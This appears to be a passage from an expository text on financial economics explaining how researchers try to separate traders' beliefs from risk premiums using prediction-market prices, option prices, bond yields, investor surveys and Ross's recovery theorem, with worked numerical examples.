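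In a Federal Reserve working paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared forecasts from Kalshi's economic contracts with forecasts from surveys and other financial markets. They concluded that Kalshi provides a valuable benchmark that updates continuously and shows a full distribution of possible outcomes. Accurate forecasts are evidence against very large errors in the prices, but a moderate risk premium could easily go unnoticed. Suppose contracts on monthly inflation cost 0.30 and pay out 25% of the time. With one such contract a month, it would take about 25 years to distinguish 25% from 30% with reasonable confidence.

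Recession contracts are harder to test. If Ben's belief of 18% is correct and the market's risk-neutral probability is 31%, an economist would need roughly 40 annual contracts to detect the difference, and the economy would have to stay much the same over that period. Sports provide thousands of outcomes a year, but the risk premium on sports contracts should be close to zero anyway.

### What compound bets add

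Observing more outcomes makes the estimate of the gap between price and frequency more precise but doesn't explain the gap. Data on a different type of bet on the same events can help explain it. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers used this idea in *Explaining the Favorite-Long Shot Bias* (2010) to study horse racing, where bettors lose far more on longshots than on favourites.

One explanation is that bettors are *risk-loving*, meaning their marginal utility rises with wealth. They would then pay more than the average payoff for a small chance of a large prize. The other is that they are risk-neutral but overestimate small chances.

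Bets on which horse will win cannot distinguish misjudged chances from a love of risk. Suppose that for each unit of payout, a bet on a horse with a 20% chance costs 0.22, and a bet on a horse with a 4% chance costs 0.06. Bettors may mistake 20% for 22% and 4% for 6%, or they may know the true chances and love risk. At these prices, a stake of 1 buys a 20% chance of about 4.5 or a 4% chance of about 16.7. Bettors who know the true chances will accept both bets if they value 4.5 five times as much as 1 and 16.7 twenty-five times as much. For any set of win prices that shows the bias, some utility function and some pattern of misperception will each fit equally well.

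An *exacta* is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Suppose the first horse has a 20% chance of winning and, if it does, the other has a 20% chance of coming second, so the true chance of winning the bet is 4%. A risk-loving bettor treats this like any other 4% chance, so the bet should cost 0.06. A bettor who misjudges each step separately will think each 20% chance is 22%, and will pay about 0.048, which is 22% of 22%.

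Snowberg and Wolfers used records of more than six million starts in US horse races between 1992 and 2001. They fitted both explanations, misperceived probabilities and a taste for risk, to bets on the winner, then used each to predict the prices of exactas and other compound bets. Misperceived probabilities predicted the actual prices better.

Their conclusion depends on how people misjudge compound chances. If a bettor works out that the exacta has a 4% chance and then mistakes 4% for 6%, she will pay 0.06, the same as the risk-loving bettor. The test can therefore reject risk-loving tastes in favour of step-by-step misperception, but it cannot distinguish those tastes from misperception of the final probability. It also treats the whole crowd as one typical bettor, which leaves out the kind of disagreement that can produce the bias in Manski's model.

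Kalshi sells *parlays*, bets that pay only if several events all happen. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlay trades over 15 days with the prices of the individual bets, or legs. The legs of each parlay were on different games, so their outcomes should be nearly independent, and each leg came from the part of the game in which prices were well calibrated. For parlays with two to four legs, the typical price was almost exactly the product of the leg prices. It was 7% higher than the product with eight legs and 31% higher with eleven, although there were few parlays that long.

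If bettors judge the chances in single games correctly and show no taste for risk there, both explanations that Snowberg and Wolfers tested predict that a parlay's price will equal the product of its legs' prices. The extra cost of long parlays must then come from something else, or from a taste for risk that appears only at extreme odds. A parlay of eight even bets wins one time in 256, which is longer odds than most single games offer. Moshrefi also considers a fee-like markup and compensation for the seller's uncertainty about the joint probability, and says the data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

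The parlays' own calibration is harder to explain. Those that cost 0.30 paid out only about 24% of the time. Most parlays at that price probably had only a few legs, and Moshrefi found no markup on those. Parlay buyers may tend to choose overpriced teams, even though prices are right on average across all trades. The shortfall could also be luck, because thousands of parlays sold over two weeks depend on the results of far fewer games.

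## Comparing option prices with historical and surveyed probabilities

The stock market offers more evidence on risk premiums than recession or sports contracts do. Its movements affect many people's wealth, records of its returns go back decades, and investors trade options on it at dozens of strikes every day. Economists have therefore tried to separate beliefs from the value of money by comparing option prices with past returns and with surveys of investors' expectations.

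### From call prices to a distribution

A *call option* gives its holder the right to buy an asset on a given date for a fixed price, called the *strike*. A call with a strike of 100 pays 8 if the share ends at 108 and nothing if it ends below 100. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger (1978), in *Prices of State-Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices*, showed how to derive a state price for every possible share price from the prices of calls with different strikes.

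Suppose calls with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 cost 8, 5 and 3. An investor who buys the 95 call and sells the 100 call pays a net 3. She receives 5 if the share ends above 100, nothing if it ends below 95, and an amount in between otherwise. A fifth of this position costs 0.60 and pays at most 1, so it is roughly an event contract on the share ending above 97.5. A fifth of the equivalent position in the 100 and 105 calls costs 0.40 and is roughly an event contract on the share ending above 102.5.

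If she buys the 0.60 position and sells the 0.40 one, she pays 0.20 for a claim that pays only if the share ends near 100. So 0.20 is roughly the price of 1 unit paid if the share ends in the five-point band from 97.5 to 102.5. (The match is not exact, because her claim pays the full 1 only at 100 and tapers to nothing at 95 and 105.)

The same calculation can be done in one step by dividing the second difference of the call prices, 8 − 2 × 5 + 3 = 1, by the square of the gap between strikes, 5² = 25. This gives 0.04 per point, or 0.20 for a five-point band.

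With a call at every strike, the second difference becomes a second derivative. Let C(K) be the price of a call with strike K. Raising the strike by a tiny amount costs the holder that amount whenever the share ends above K, so the rate at which C falls is the price of an event contract on the share ending above K. Raising K again removes only the states right at K from that contract, so the rate at which the slope changes is the state price at K, per point. The risk-neutral density is therefore

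q(K) = e^(rT) × C''(K)

where r is the riskless interest rate and T is the time until the option expires. The factor e^(rT) undoes the discounting. If a riskless bond costs 0.975, as in the slump example, the band's price of 0.20 becomes a risk-neutral probability of about 0.205.

This method assumes nothing about traders' beliefs or about how share prices move. But it needs call prices at every strike, and exchanges list only some strikes. Second differences also magnify errors. A misquote of 5.10 for the 100 call would lower the price of the band from 0.20 to 0.16. Researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to option prices before they differentiate it. They also have to assume a shape for the distribution below the lowest strike, where crashes lie, and above the highest.

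### Dividing by past frequencies

Economists usually get from the risk-neutral distribution to the value of money by estimating real-world probabilities from past returns. They may smooth a histogram of monthly returns, or fit a statistical model in which volatility changes over time. They then divide the state price of each band by its estimated probability and call the ratio the pricing kernel. If the band around 100 has a state price of 0.20, and the share ended in that band in a quarter of comparable past periods, the kernel there would be 0.20/0.25 = 0.80.

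The result measures the value of money only if traders' beliefs match the historical frequencies. Write b for a trader's belief about a band and p for its estimated frequency. The ratio is then

(b/p) × β × u'(W)/u'(W₀)

If traders think a crash is twice as likely as the record suggests, b/p is 2 and the kernel in a crash comes out twice as high as it should. (Some theorists try to avoid past returns altogether by restricting the form of the kernel instead.)

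In theory, the kernel for a broad stock index should slope downwards all the way, because investors are richer and their marginal utility is lower when the index is higher. Jens Jackwerth tested this on S&P 500 options from 1986 to 1995 in *Recovering Risk Aversion from Option Prices and Realized Returns* (2000). His estimates agreed with the theory before the crash of October 1987, but after it the kernel sloped upwards over a stretch in the middle of the distribution.

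Joshua Rosenberg and Robert Engle (2002) found a similar upward stretch, for small changes in the index, in *Empirical Pricing Kernels*. 

*Nonparametric Risk Management and Implied Risk Aversion* (Yacine Aït-Sahalia and Andrew Lo, 2000) uses options from 1993 to estimate risk aversion. The estimate varies widely with the level of the index, in a way that no standard utility function predicts.

Economists call the upward stretch the *pricing kernel puzzle*. Taken literally, it means investors value an extra dollar more after a small gain than after a small loss.

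### What could produce the upward stretch

One explanation is that the probability estimates are out of date. A long record of returns mixes calm months with turbulent ones, but investors pricing options in a calm month know that it is calm. The invented figures below show what can happen when an economist divides option prices by the long-run frequencies.

| Return over the month | Risk-neutral probability | Long-run frequency | Ratio | Investors' belief this month | Ratio |
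|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −8% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| −8% to −2% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| −2% to +3% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Above +3% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The puzzle is that the ratio rises from 0.91 to 1.10 in the middle of the table when it is calculated with long-run frequencies, although it falls throughout the table when calculated with the investors' own beliefs. Matthew Linn, Sophie Shive and Tyler Shumway (2018) pursued this idea in *Pricing Kernel Monotonicity and Conditional Information*. They designed an estimator that reflects the information investors had when they set option prices. Using S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2012, they found a kernel that slopes downwards throughout.

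Jackwerth thought mistaken prices were the most likely cause. He simulated trading strategies that exploited the apparent errors, and they earned excess returns even after he allowed for trading costs and the possibility of further crashes. But such profits would also appear if investors knew the odds and paid extra for protection against a crash.

Disagreement among investors could also change the kernel's shape, since the richest or most risk-tolerant traders in each range of returns may hold different beliefs. Alexandre Ziegler (2007), in *Why Does Implied Risk Aversion Smile?*, found that disagreement could distort the estimates considerably but would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole pattern. Other economists argue that investors care about volatility as well as the level of the index, or that the historical record lacks disasters that investors reasonably fear.

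Out-of-date probabilities seem the best explanation of the upward stretch, because it disappears when the estimates use current information. But a kernel that slopes downwards, as theory predicts, can still contain mistaken beliefs. In the last column of the table, the ratio of 3.00 for a crash might mean that investors judge the chance of a crash correctly and value money highly after one. It might equally mean that they think a crash is twice as likely as it is and value money after one half as highly as in the first case. Both explanations imply a downward-sloping kernel, so theory doesn't rule out either.

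### Bond prices and observed defaults

Corporate bonds allow the same comparison for the risk that a company fails to pay its debts. A bond buyer who loses 60% of her money in a default breaks even if the extra yield on the bond is 60% of the yearly chance of default. Dividing the extra yield by 0.6 therefore gives the risk-neutral default rate.

John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White (2005) made this calculation in *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums*, using bond yields from 1996 to 2004. They compared the results with defaults that the rating agency Moody's recorded from 1970 to 2003. The last column below is 60% of the gap between the two rates, which is the buyer's extra return if defaults occur at the historical rate.

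| Rating | Observed default rate, % a year | Rate implied by bond prices, % a year | Ratio | Extra return, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaa | 0.04 | 0.67 | 16.8 | 0.38 |
| Aa | 0.06 | 0.78 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
| A | 0.13 | 1.28 | 9.8 | 0.69 |
| Baa | 0.47 | 2.38 | 5.1 | 1.15 |
| Ba | 2.40 | 5.07 | 2.1 | 1.60 |
| B | 7.49 | 9.02 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Caa and lower | 16.90 | 21.30 | 1.3 | 2.64 |

At the historical rate, fewer than one in a hundred A-rated companies would default within seven years. The implied rate is about one in twelve, so mistaking it for a forecast would lead someone to expect far too many defaults.

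The ratio is largest for the safest bonds, where the absolute gap is smallest. Holders of A-rated bonds are only 0.69 points a year better off than holders of riskless bonds, even though their ratio of 9.8 looks like extreme pessimism or risk aversion. If the value of money explained the whole ratio, a dollar would have to be worth about ten times as much on average when such companies default as it is in general. Defaults cluster in recessions, when money is worth more, but a factor of ten is hard to believe.

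Hull and his co-authors discuss several other reasons for the gap. Corporate bonds are harder to sell than government bonds, so buyers want a higher yield. Investors may allow for depressions worse than anything since 1970. The risk is also hard to spread, because a bond pays a little extra in most years and loses a great deal in a few, and even a large portfolio can suffer an unlucky run. Of these reasons, only the fear of depressions concerns belief. The difficulty of selling a bond also raises the implied default rate, although it is neither a belief nor an attitude to risk.

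### Asking investors what they expect

A survey could in principle measure expectations that can't be inferred from prices alone. In the slump example, Anna, Ben and Clara are all content with the same prices, but they expect average returns on the share of about 15%, 10% and 2.6% respectively, so an interviewer could tell them apart by asking for their forecasts.

In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sources of investors' stated expectations from 1963 to 2011. The six tended to move together. Investors expected higher returns after the market had risen and when share prices were high. Statistical models fitted to past returns forecast lower returns at those times, because high prices relative to dividends have tended to precede low returns.

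This is a serious problem for methods that divide prices by historical frequencies. Suppose share prices are high, the statistical forecast for next year's return is 4%, and riskless bonds pay 2%. An economist who assumes that investors share the forecast will conclude that they accept a premium of only 2 percentage points and hardly mind risk. If investors actually expect 10%, they believe they are getting a premium of 8 points, and the economist has mistaken their optimism for tolerance for risk.

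To defend the assumption that investors' beliefs are accurate, Cochrane suggested that people who answer surveys may report a risk-neutral expectation, which gives extra weight to outcomes in which they would be short of money. Their answers would then mix belief with the value of money, as prices do, and a survey could not separate the two.

Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2019), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, found a simple way to test this. If an investor can trade both shares and riskless bonds, her risk-neutral expected return on shares equals the riskless rate, regardless of her beliefs or risk aversion. If Anna, Ben and Clara answered as Cochrane suggests, they would all say 2.6%.

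Actual respondents gave much higher numbers.

| Survey of one-year returns | Period | Average forecast minus riskless rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officers | 2000–2016 | 3.9 |
| Investors with at least $10,000 in securities | 1999–2003 | 6.6 |
| Wealthy individuals | 1999–2015 | 5.0 |
| Professional investors | 1999–2015 | 5.2 |

Random error in the answers cannot plausibly explain gaps of this size. Among the surveys and horizons that Adam and colleagues tested, only the median ten-year forecast of wealthy individuals was not reliably different from the riskless rate. The results barely changed when they replaced government bond yields with mortgage rates, which may be closer to what a household pays to borrow.

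In many of the surveys, the gap also varied with share prices, and random error should not vary this way. When prices were high relative to dividends, individuals and chief financial officers tended to expect a larger premium over the riskless rate, although the relationship was often weak. Professional investors generally expected a smaller premium. Greenwood and Shleifer found a stronger relationship partly because they studied total expected returns, which include the riskless rate. Interest rates in these years were high when share prices were high, so subtracting them weakens the relationship.

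People might still adjust their forecasts towards bad outcomes, but by too little to lower the forecast return to the riskless rate. Adam and colleagues tested this by comparing forecasts with the returns that followed. The forecasts were about right on average, and respondents were too optimistic roughly as often as too pessimistic.

This is good evidence against a general habit of pessimistic answers, but it does not rule out partial adjustment. An investor who is too optimistic but shades her answers towards bad outcomes could also be right on average. Treating survey answers as beliefs still requires assuming that people answer the question they are asked. That seems much safer than assuming that their beliefs match the historical record, which the surveys contradict.

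Surveys have other limits as a replacement for the historical record. If respondents give only an expected return, there are no surveyed probabilities by which to divide the option prices for each range of returns. The average respondent's beliefs may also have little effect on prices, since a few large investors can hold much of the money.

### Inflation on Kalshi and in professional forecasts

Inflation contracts give a distribution that researchers can compare with professional forecasts. Kalshi sells contracts on whether a figure will exceed various thresholds, so the price of a range is the difference between the prices of the contracts at its two ends. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, give an example for the US central bank's interest rate in December 2025. The contract on a rate above 4% cost 0.40 and the contract on a rate above 4.25% cost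 0.22, so the price of the range between them was 0.18.

Some researchers treat surveys as free of risk premiums because forecasters have no money at stake. If they are right, and forecasters and traders hold similar beliefs, any difference between Kalshi prices and survey forecasts comes from how much traders value money in different outcomes or from the mechanics of trading.

Near the middle of the distribution, market and survey forecasts differed little in accuracy. On the day of publication, the average error in Kalshi's mean forecast of headline inflation was 0.069 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for the median of economists polled by Bloomberg. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, both errors were 0.070.

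Kalshi prices and surveys differed more on extreme outcomes. During 2025, the prices implied considerably higher probabilities of inflation above 4% and of a shrinking economy. Diercks and colleagues say that risk premiums and the difference between amateur traders and professional forecasters might explain this. People who fear these outcomes would pay extra for contracts that insure against them, but amateurs might also think the outcomes are more likely than professionals do. Contracts on unlikely outcomes also trade rarely, so some of their prices are out of date.

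If a forecast distribution is right, the published figure should fall in each tenth of it about 10% of the time. Diercks and colleagues found that low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than the distributions implied, with p-values between about 0.03 and 0.06. They interpret this as some evidence of a premium on contracts that pay when inflation or unemployment is high. They found no clear mismatch for core inflation or interest rates.

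*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* suggests the opposite for inflation. It compared Kalshi prices an hour before publication with 77 monthly headline and core inflation figures. On average, the contracts implied about a 23% chance of a monthly rise above 0.4%, and such rises occurred 26% of the time. A premium on high inflation should make the implied probability higher than the frequency. However, the two papers used different contracts, and a few dozen months of data are too few to tell whether a difference of three percentage points is due to chance.

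The same paper shows that a distribution can change while its centre does not. After inflation exceeded forecasts by 0.1 percentage points in one month, Kalshi's mean forecast for the next month did not move away from the median forecast of economists polled by Reuters. But contracts on monthly inflation above 0.3% cost 4.7 cents more, even after allowing for the Reuters forecast. Traders may have thought high inflation had become more likely, or the surprise may have made them keener to insure against it.

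The extra weight on high inflation was useful for forecasting. Headline inflation exceeded 0.4% in 13 of the months studied. The Reuters median was above 0.4% in eight of those months, while Kalshi prices implied at least an even chance of high inflation in ten, with one false alarm. That advantage is based on only two months, but it would be useful to forecasters whether it came from traders' beliefs or from their demand for insurance.

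### Two markets for nearly the same event

When a Kalshi or Polymarket contract has a close equivalent in the options market, researchers can compare two risk-neutral probabilities of almost the same event. If people could trade freely in both markets, any gap between the two probabilities would be an arbitrage opportunity, whatever traders believed. A lasting gap therefore means that something keeps traders from closing it, such as fees, tied-up cash, legal limits or lack of attention.

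Prices can differ even between two prediction markets. Crane and Strumpf found that in October and early November 2024, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5 cents, 2.4 cents above Kalshi's. During that period a single trader, using several accounts, reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Polymarket. Both prices were for the same event, so the gap cannot come from a difference in real-world probability.

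If money moves slowly, each market has its own traders with their own beliefs and needs. The ratio between the two markets' risk-neutral odds is then

(ratio of believed odds) × (ratio of relative marginal utilities)

where relative marginal utility is the value of a dollar if the event occurs, divided by its value if not. A gap between two prices therefore has the same ambiguity as a single price.

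Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would end a month above a given price. For $27,000 at the end of September 2023, Polymarket's price averaged 0.404 and the value implied by Binance options averaged 0.348, a gap of 5.6 cents that made Polymarket's odds about 27% higher. Polymarket traders may have put the odds of a rise that much higher than option traders did, or an extra dollar after a rise may have been worth relatively more to them. The second explanation is plausible because option traders who own a lot of Bitcoin would be richer after a rise and would value another dollar less.

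The average gap across three such contracts was 6.3 cents, or 11 cents when Portnaya used options from another exchange, Deribit. Gaps in the September contract typically took about four hours to shrink by half. She considers overpriced longshots, slow arbitrage and different risk adjustments as explanations, and leans towards the first because the gap was largest when options implied a low probability. Measurement error alone would produce some of that pattern, since underestimating the option-implied probability also makes the gap look larger.

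The option-implied values may be too low. Portnaya calculates them with the Black–Scholes formula, the standard option-pricing model, which assumes the same volatility at every strike. The volatility implied by Bitcoin options tends to fall as the strike rises. This makes call prices fall faster as the strike increases, which *raises* the price of a contract on Bitcoin ending above the threshold. With two weeks left, a drop in volatility of one percentage point per $1,000 of strike would add roughly 2 cents to the option-implied value and narrow the gap. Portnaya, however, cites the same pattern to argue that a more realistic model would widen the gap. The Bitcoin evidence is also limited to three contracts, which ended in August and September 2023. Portnaya made the same comparison for four contracts on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, from February and March 2023, and found that Polymarket's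 price was slightly below the option-implied value in three of them and 19 cents above it in the fourth.

Fabi, Marfè and colleagues (2026), in *Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, avoided that problem by applying the Breeden–Litzenberger formula to Deribit options with a different volatility at each strike. They compared the results with 255 Bitcoin bets on Polymarket from 2024 and 2025. The two series had an average correlation of 0.97 for bets on whether Bitcoin would end above a given price and 0.83 for bets on whether it would end within a range.

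Correlation measures whether two prices move together, not whether they are equal. A Polymarket price that was always 6 cents above the option-implied price would have a correlation of 1 with it, so these figures do not contradict Portnaya's.

Polymarket also sells bets on whether Bitcoin will touch a given price at any time before a deadline. Call prices for a single date give the distribution of Bitcoin's price only on that date, so Fabi and colleagues had to use an approximation based on the Black–Scholes model for these bets. The correlations were lower, at 0.79 and 0.73, one for rises and the other for falls, and the approximation may account for part of the difference.

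The direction of the gap can help explain it. The table shows how Polymarket's price would compare with the option-implied price if Polymarket bettors had no other stake in Bitcoin.

| Reason for the gap | Bet on a large rise | Bet on a large fall |
|---|---|---|
| Option traders own Bitcoin and want insurance against a fall | Polymarket higher | Polymarket lower |
| Option traders pay extra for protection against large moves either way | Polymarket lower | Polymarket lower |
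| Polymarket bettors overpay for longshots | Polymarket higher | Polymarket higher |

In *Are Decentralized Prediction Markets Efficient?*, a written summary of the same project, Fabi and colleagues report that Polymarket's prices were higher for extreme bets in both directions, such as Bitcoin reaching $200,000 or falling below $40,000. This fits the last row and suggests that Polymarket's bettors caused the difference, but it doesn't show whether they misjudged the chances or enjoyed the gamble.

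A master's thesis at Aalborg University, *The informational content of prediction markets* (2026), found the opposite for 258 monthly bets on Bitcoin touching a price. Polymarket's prices were below the values implied by options and close to those implied by how much Bitcoin's price had been moving. The thesis attributes the gap to the extra amount that option buyers pay for protection against volatility, as in the middle row. The studies seem to disagree. Both results could be true if only extreme bets are overpriced, but Fabi and colleagues report persistent overpricing of touch bets more generally.

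When two markets imply different probabilities, a survey can help show which one contains the premium. In 2025, options on SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans, implied that the most likely outcome for the last quarter was no cut in interest rates. Diercks and colleagues found that both Kalshi prices and a survey of market professionals indicated a higher probability of a cut. They suggest that large institutions were using the options to insure against rates staying high. But part of the difference arose because SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points above the rate that Kalshi's contracts track, which is enough to noticeably change the implied chance of a quarter-point cut.

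## Theorems that recover beliefs from prices or asset demand

Comparing option prices with past returns or surveys requires information from outside the market. Ross (2015) proved in *The Recovery Theorem* that, under certain assumptions, state prices alone determine both the probabilities and the pricing kernel. The earlier count found more unknowns than prices, but Ross's assumptions reduce the number of unknown kernel values in an economy with n states from n × n to n.

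### From state prices to probabilities

Suppose the economy is always in one of n states. Let A_ij be the price, when the economy is in state i, of 1 unit paid next year if the economy is then in state j. These prices form a square table, or matrix, with a row for each current state. Let p_ij be the probability of moving from i to j, u_i the marginal utility in state i, and δ the time discount. The formula for state prices becomes

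A_ij = δ × p_ij × u_j/u_i

Ross's crucial assumption is that each state has a single marginal utility, however the economy got there. To solve for the marginal utilities, divide both sides by u_j and add up over all the states j. The probabilities in a row add up to 1, so they disappear. Writing z_i for 1/u_i leaves

sum over j of A_ij × z_j = δ × z_i

A list z with this property is an *eigenvector* of the matrix A, and δ is its *eigenvalue*: multiplying z by the matrix only rescales it. A matrix can have several eigenvectors, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem says that a matrix like this one has just one whose entries are all positive, apart from its overall scale. Marginal utilities are positive, so this is the one to use. The probabilities are then

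p_ij = A_ij × z_j/(δ × z_i)

Take an economy with two states, normal times and a slump. In normal times the chance of a slump next year is 0.1, and in a slump the chance of recovery is 0.5. The time discount is 0.95, and marginal utility is 1 in normal times and 2 in a slump. The formula gives these prices:

| State today | Price of 1 unit paid in normal times | Price of 1 unit paid in a slump |
|---|---|---|
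| Normal | 0.855 | 0.19 |
| Slump | 0.2375 | 0.475 |

An observer who knows only these four prices can set z to 1 in normal times and call its value in a slump z. She then has two equations:

0.855 + 0.19z = δ and 0.2375 + 0.475z = δz

One solution is z = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. She can discard the other, z = −2.5 and δ = 0.38, because it makes marginal utility negative. The chance of a slump after a normal year is then 0.19 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.10, and the chance of recovery from a slump is 0.2375/(0.95 × 0.5) = 0.50. She has recovered the true probabilities without any record of past slumps. The risk-neutral probability of a slump after a normal year is higher, at 0.19/1.045, or about 0.18.

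The method infers risk aversion from how interest rates change between states. Each row sums to the price of a riskless bond, which is 1.045 in normal times and 0.7125 in a slump, so the interest rate is about −4% in normal times and 40% in a slump. People in a slump expect to be better off soon, so they will only save if the return is very high. In normal times they worry about a slump, so they will pay more than 1 today for 1 next year.

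If the interest rate were the same in every state, all the rows would have the same sum, and the positive eigenvector would have equal entries. Ross proves that the recovered probabilities would then be the risk-neutral ones. This is correct within his assumptions, because only risk-neutral investors would produce constant interest rates. But anyone who applies the method to an economy that violates those assumptions and has steady interest rates will conclude that investors are nearly risk-neutral, whatever their real attitudes to risk.

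### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No arbitrage, and a known price for every move between states | Markets that lack some state claims |
| A finite number of states | Consumption that can grow without limit |
| The economy can eventually get from any state to any other | Changes that nothing can reverse |
| Marginal utility depends only on the current state | Lasting losses, or tastes shaped by past consumption |
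| Prices and probabilities depend on the state, not the date | A given index level meaning something different in 2011 and 2026 |

The theorem takes the whole matrix A as given. The last assumption is needed only to estimate the matrix, because nobody can observe the prices that would hold today if the economy were in a different state.

Ross uses two hypothetical economies to show how much the limit on growth matters. In the first, investors have relative risk aversion of 3, and next year's consumption has the same distribution whatever happens this year. Ross divides the possible outcomes into 11 bands and calculates the state prices. Applied to these prices, his method recovers the probabilities, the pricing kernel and the time discount exactly.

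In the second economy, consumption grows by a random percentage each year. State prices then depend only on the size of the change, not on the starting level, and the method no longer gives a single answer. Any exponential function of log consumption satisfies the equation for z, so the equation has a continuum of positive solutions, each with a different average growth rate. Cutting off the highest and lowest levels of consumption would leave a finite matrix and a single answer, but Ross acknowledges that this treats marginal utility as constant beyond the cutoffs. He suggests checking whether the answer changes when the cutoffs move.

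### When a slump does lasting damage

Now suppose that entering a slump also makes people permanently poorer. In the two-state economy, marginal utility still doubles during a slump, but moving from normal times into a slump now doubles it a second time, permanently. Each normal year that follows another normal year permanently lowers it by a ninth. The true probabilities stay the same.

The price of the slump claim in normal times rises to 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.38, and the price of the normal claim falls to 0.95 × 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.76. The second row of the matrix does not change. The positive eigenvector is still (1, 0.5) and its eigenvalue is still 0.95, so the method gives a slump probability of 0.38 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.20.

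| In normal times | No lasting damage | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a slump next year | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Price of the slump claim | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Probability from Ross's method | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The method's estimate of the chance of a slump is double the true value. Someone who trusted it would expect the economy to spend two years in seven in a slump, rather than the true one in six. She could not detect the error from prices, because the same prices would hold if slumps did no lasting damage and investors believed the chance was 0.20.

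Borovička and colleagues show that this is a general problem. They split any pricing kernel in this kind of economy into a constant time discount, a ratio that depends only on the starting and ending states, and a *martingale*. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. In the example, the martingale is the permanent change in marginal utility. It is multiplied by 8/9 with probability 0.9 and by 2 with probability 0.1, which averages to 1.

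Ross's formula includes the discount and the ratio but omits the martingale, so the probabilities it recovers include the martingale's effect. The recovered probability of each move is the true probability times the martingale's growth in that move, which gives 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 for one move and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the other. The method finds investors' beliefs only if the martingale never changes.

The method still recovers the right probabilities if consumption grows by the same percentage every year, apart from temporary ups and downs, although the eigenvalue then reflects both impatience and growth. The problem arises when growth is uncertain and its effects last, as is common in economists' models of consumption.

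*Recursive preferences* cause the same problem even without permanent changes in consumption. An investor with these preferences cares today about news that affects her distant future, and her risk aversion is separate from her willingness to shift consumption between years. Suppose she consumes 1 in normal times and 0.5 in a slump, her time discount factor is 0.95, and her risk aversion is 10. If she believes the probability of a slump is 10%, Ross's method would recover about 16% under the version of these preferences that Borovička and colleagues use, because a slump is bad news about later years as well as a bad year.

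The algebra in Borovička and colleagues' example shows that recursive preferences violate Ross's assumption except in special cases, such as a risk aversion of 1, although Ross says in a footnote that they satisfy it. The kernel depends on how good the investor's prospects turn out to be compared with what she expected, and that comparison does not reduce to a ratio of one number for each state.

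Borovička and colleagues also applied the method to a model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which investors have recursive preferences and both the growth rate and the volatility of consumption change slowly. The recovered probabilities were very close to the risk-neutral ones and far from the model's true ones. They present this as evidence only that the error could be large. In the 2014 working-paper version, they also argue that actual asset prices are evidence of a substantial gap.

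The returns on bonds that mature in the very distant future give one reason to expect a gap. Under Ross's assumption, the return on such a bond is the inverse of the pricing kernel in every state, so no portfolio has a higher expected log return under the recovered probabilities. Yet US shares have beaten bonds over a long period. If the recovered probabilities are investors' beliefs, then either investors were persistently too pessimistic about shares or shareholders were lucky for decades.

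One could formally restore the method's assumptions by treating lasting damage as a state that takes a very long time to reverse, on the grounds that no loss is literally permanent. But Borovička and colleagues find that identification becomes tenuous in this case, for much the same reason that Ross's answer in a growing economy can depend on the cutoffs.

### Recovery from today's prices alone

Ross's matrix includes prices from every starting state, but only prices from the current state can be observed. *Generalized recovery* (Jensen, Lando and Pedersen, 2019) compares the rest to prices in "parallel universes". Ross estimates them from claims that pay at different future dates, assuming that a move between two states has the same price whenever it happens. Jensen and colleagues think real prices are unlikely to satisfy this assumption.

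Even if they do, the missing rows may remain unknown. Jensen and colleagues give an example with three states in which an economy that starts in state 1 is equally likely to be in any of them at every future date. This could be because each state is equally likely to be followed by any of the three, or because states 2 and 3 tend to persist and, when they end, lead only to state 1. Prices quoted in state 1 can be identical in the two cases.

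Their own method uses only prices quoted today, for T future dates and S states, and doesn't restrict the probabilities at each date. There are S × T prices. The unknowns are the time discount, S − 1 ratios of marginal utilities, and S − 1 probabilities for each date. Each extra date adds S prices but only S − 1 unknowns, and the additional price helps determine the discount and the marginal utilities. Recovery is possible, apart from unusual cases, when there are at least as many dates as states.

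The two-state economy without lasting damage shows how this works. In normal times, claims that pay in two years cost 0.77615 for normal times and 0.2527 for a slump. Let z again be the inverse of marginal utility in a slump. The one-year and two-year prices give

0.855 + 0.19z = δ and 0.77615 + 0.2527z = δ²

Squaring the first equation and setting it equal to the second gives z = 0.5 or z = −2.5, the same two values as before. The positive value gives the correct chances of a slump, 10% one year from now and 14% two years from now.

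This solution also assumes that marginal utility depends only on the state, so the objection about lasting damage still applies. With the second set of prices, the two-year claims cost 0.66785 and 0.4693. The equations give z = 0.5 again and a slump probability of 0.20 after one year, twice the true value.

The count also shows why growth is a problem without using martingales. If the economy can rise above its previous highest level or fall below its previous lowest each year, every extra date adds at least two new states, so the number of dates never reaches the number of states.

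Jensen and colleagues get around this by assuming a formula for marginal utility with only a few unknown parameters. They tested the method on a model by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott in which consumption either grows by 5.4% or shrinks by 1.8% each year, and a good year is more likely after a bad year than after a good one. Using 20 years of state prices and assuming constant relative risk aversion, the method recovered the correct probabilities, risk aversion of 4 and discount factor of 0.98. When they made each year's growth independent of the previous year's, interest rates were the same for every maturity and a continuum of solutions fitted the prices, even though they still used the correct formula for marginal utility.

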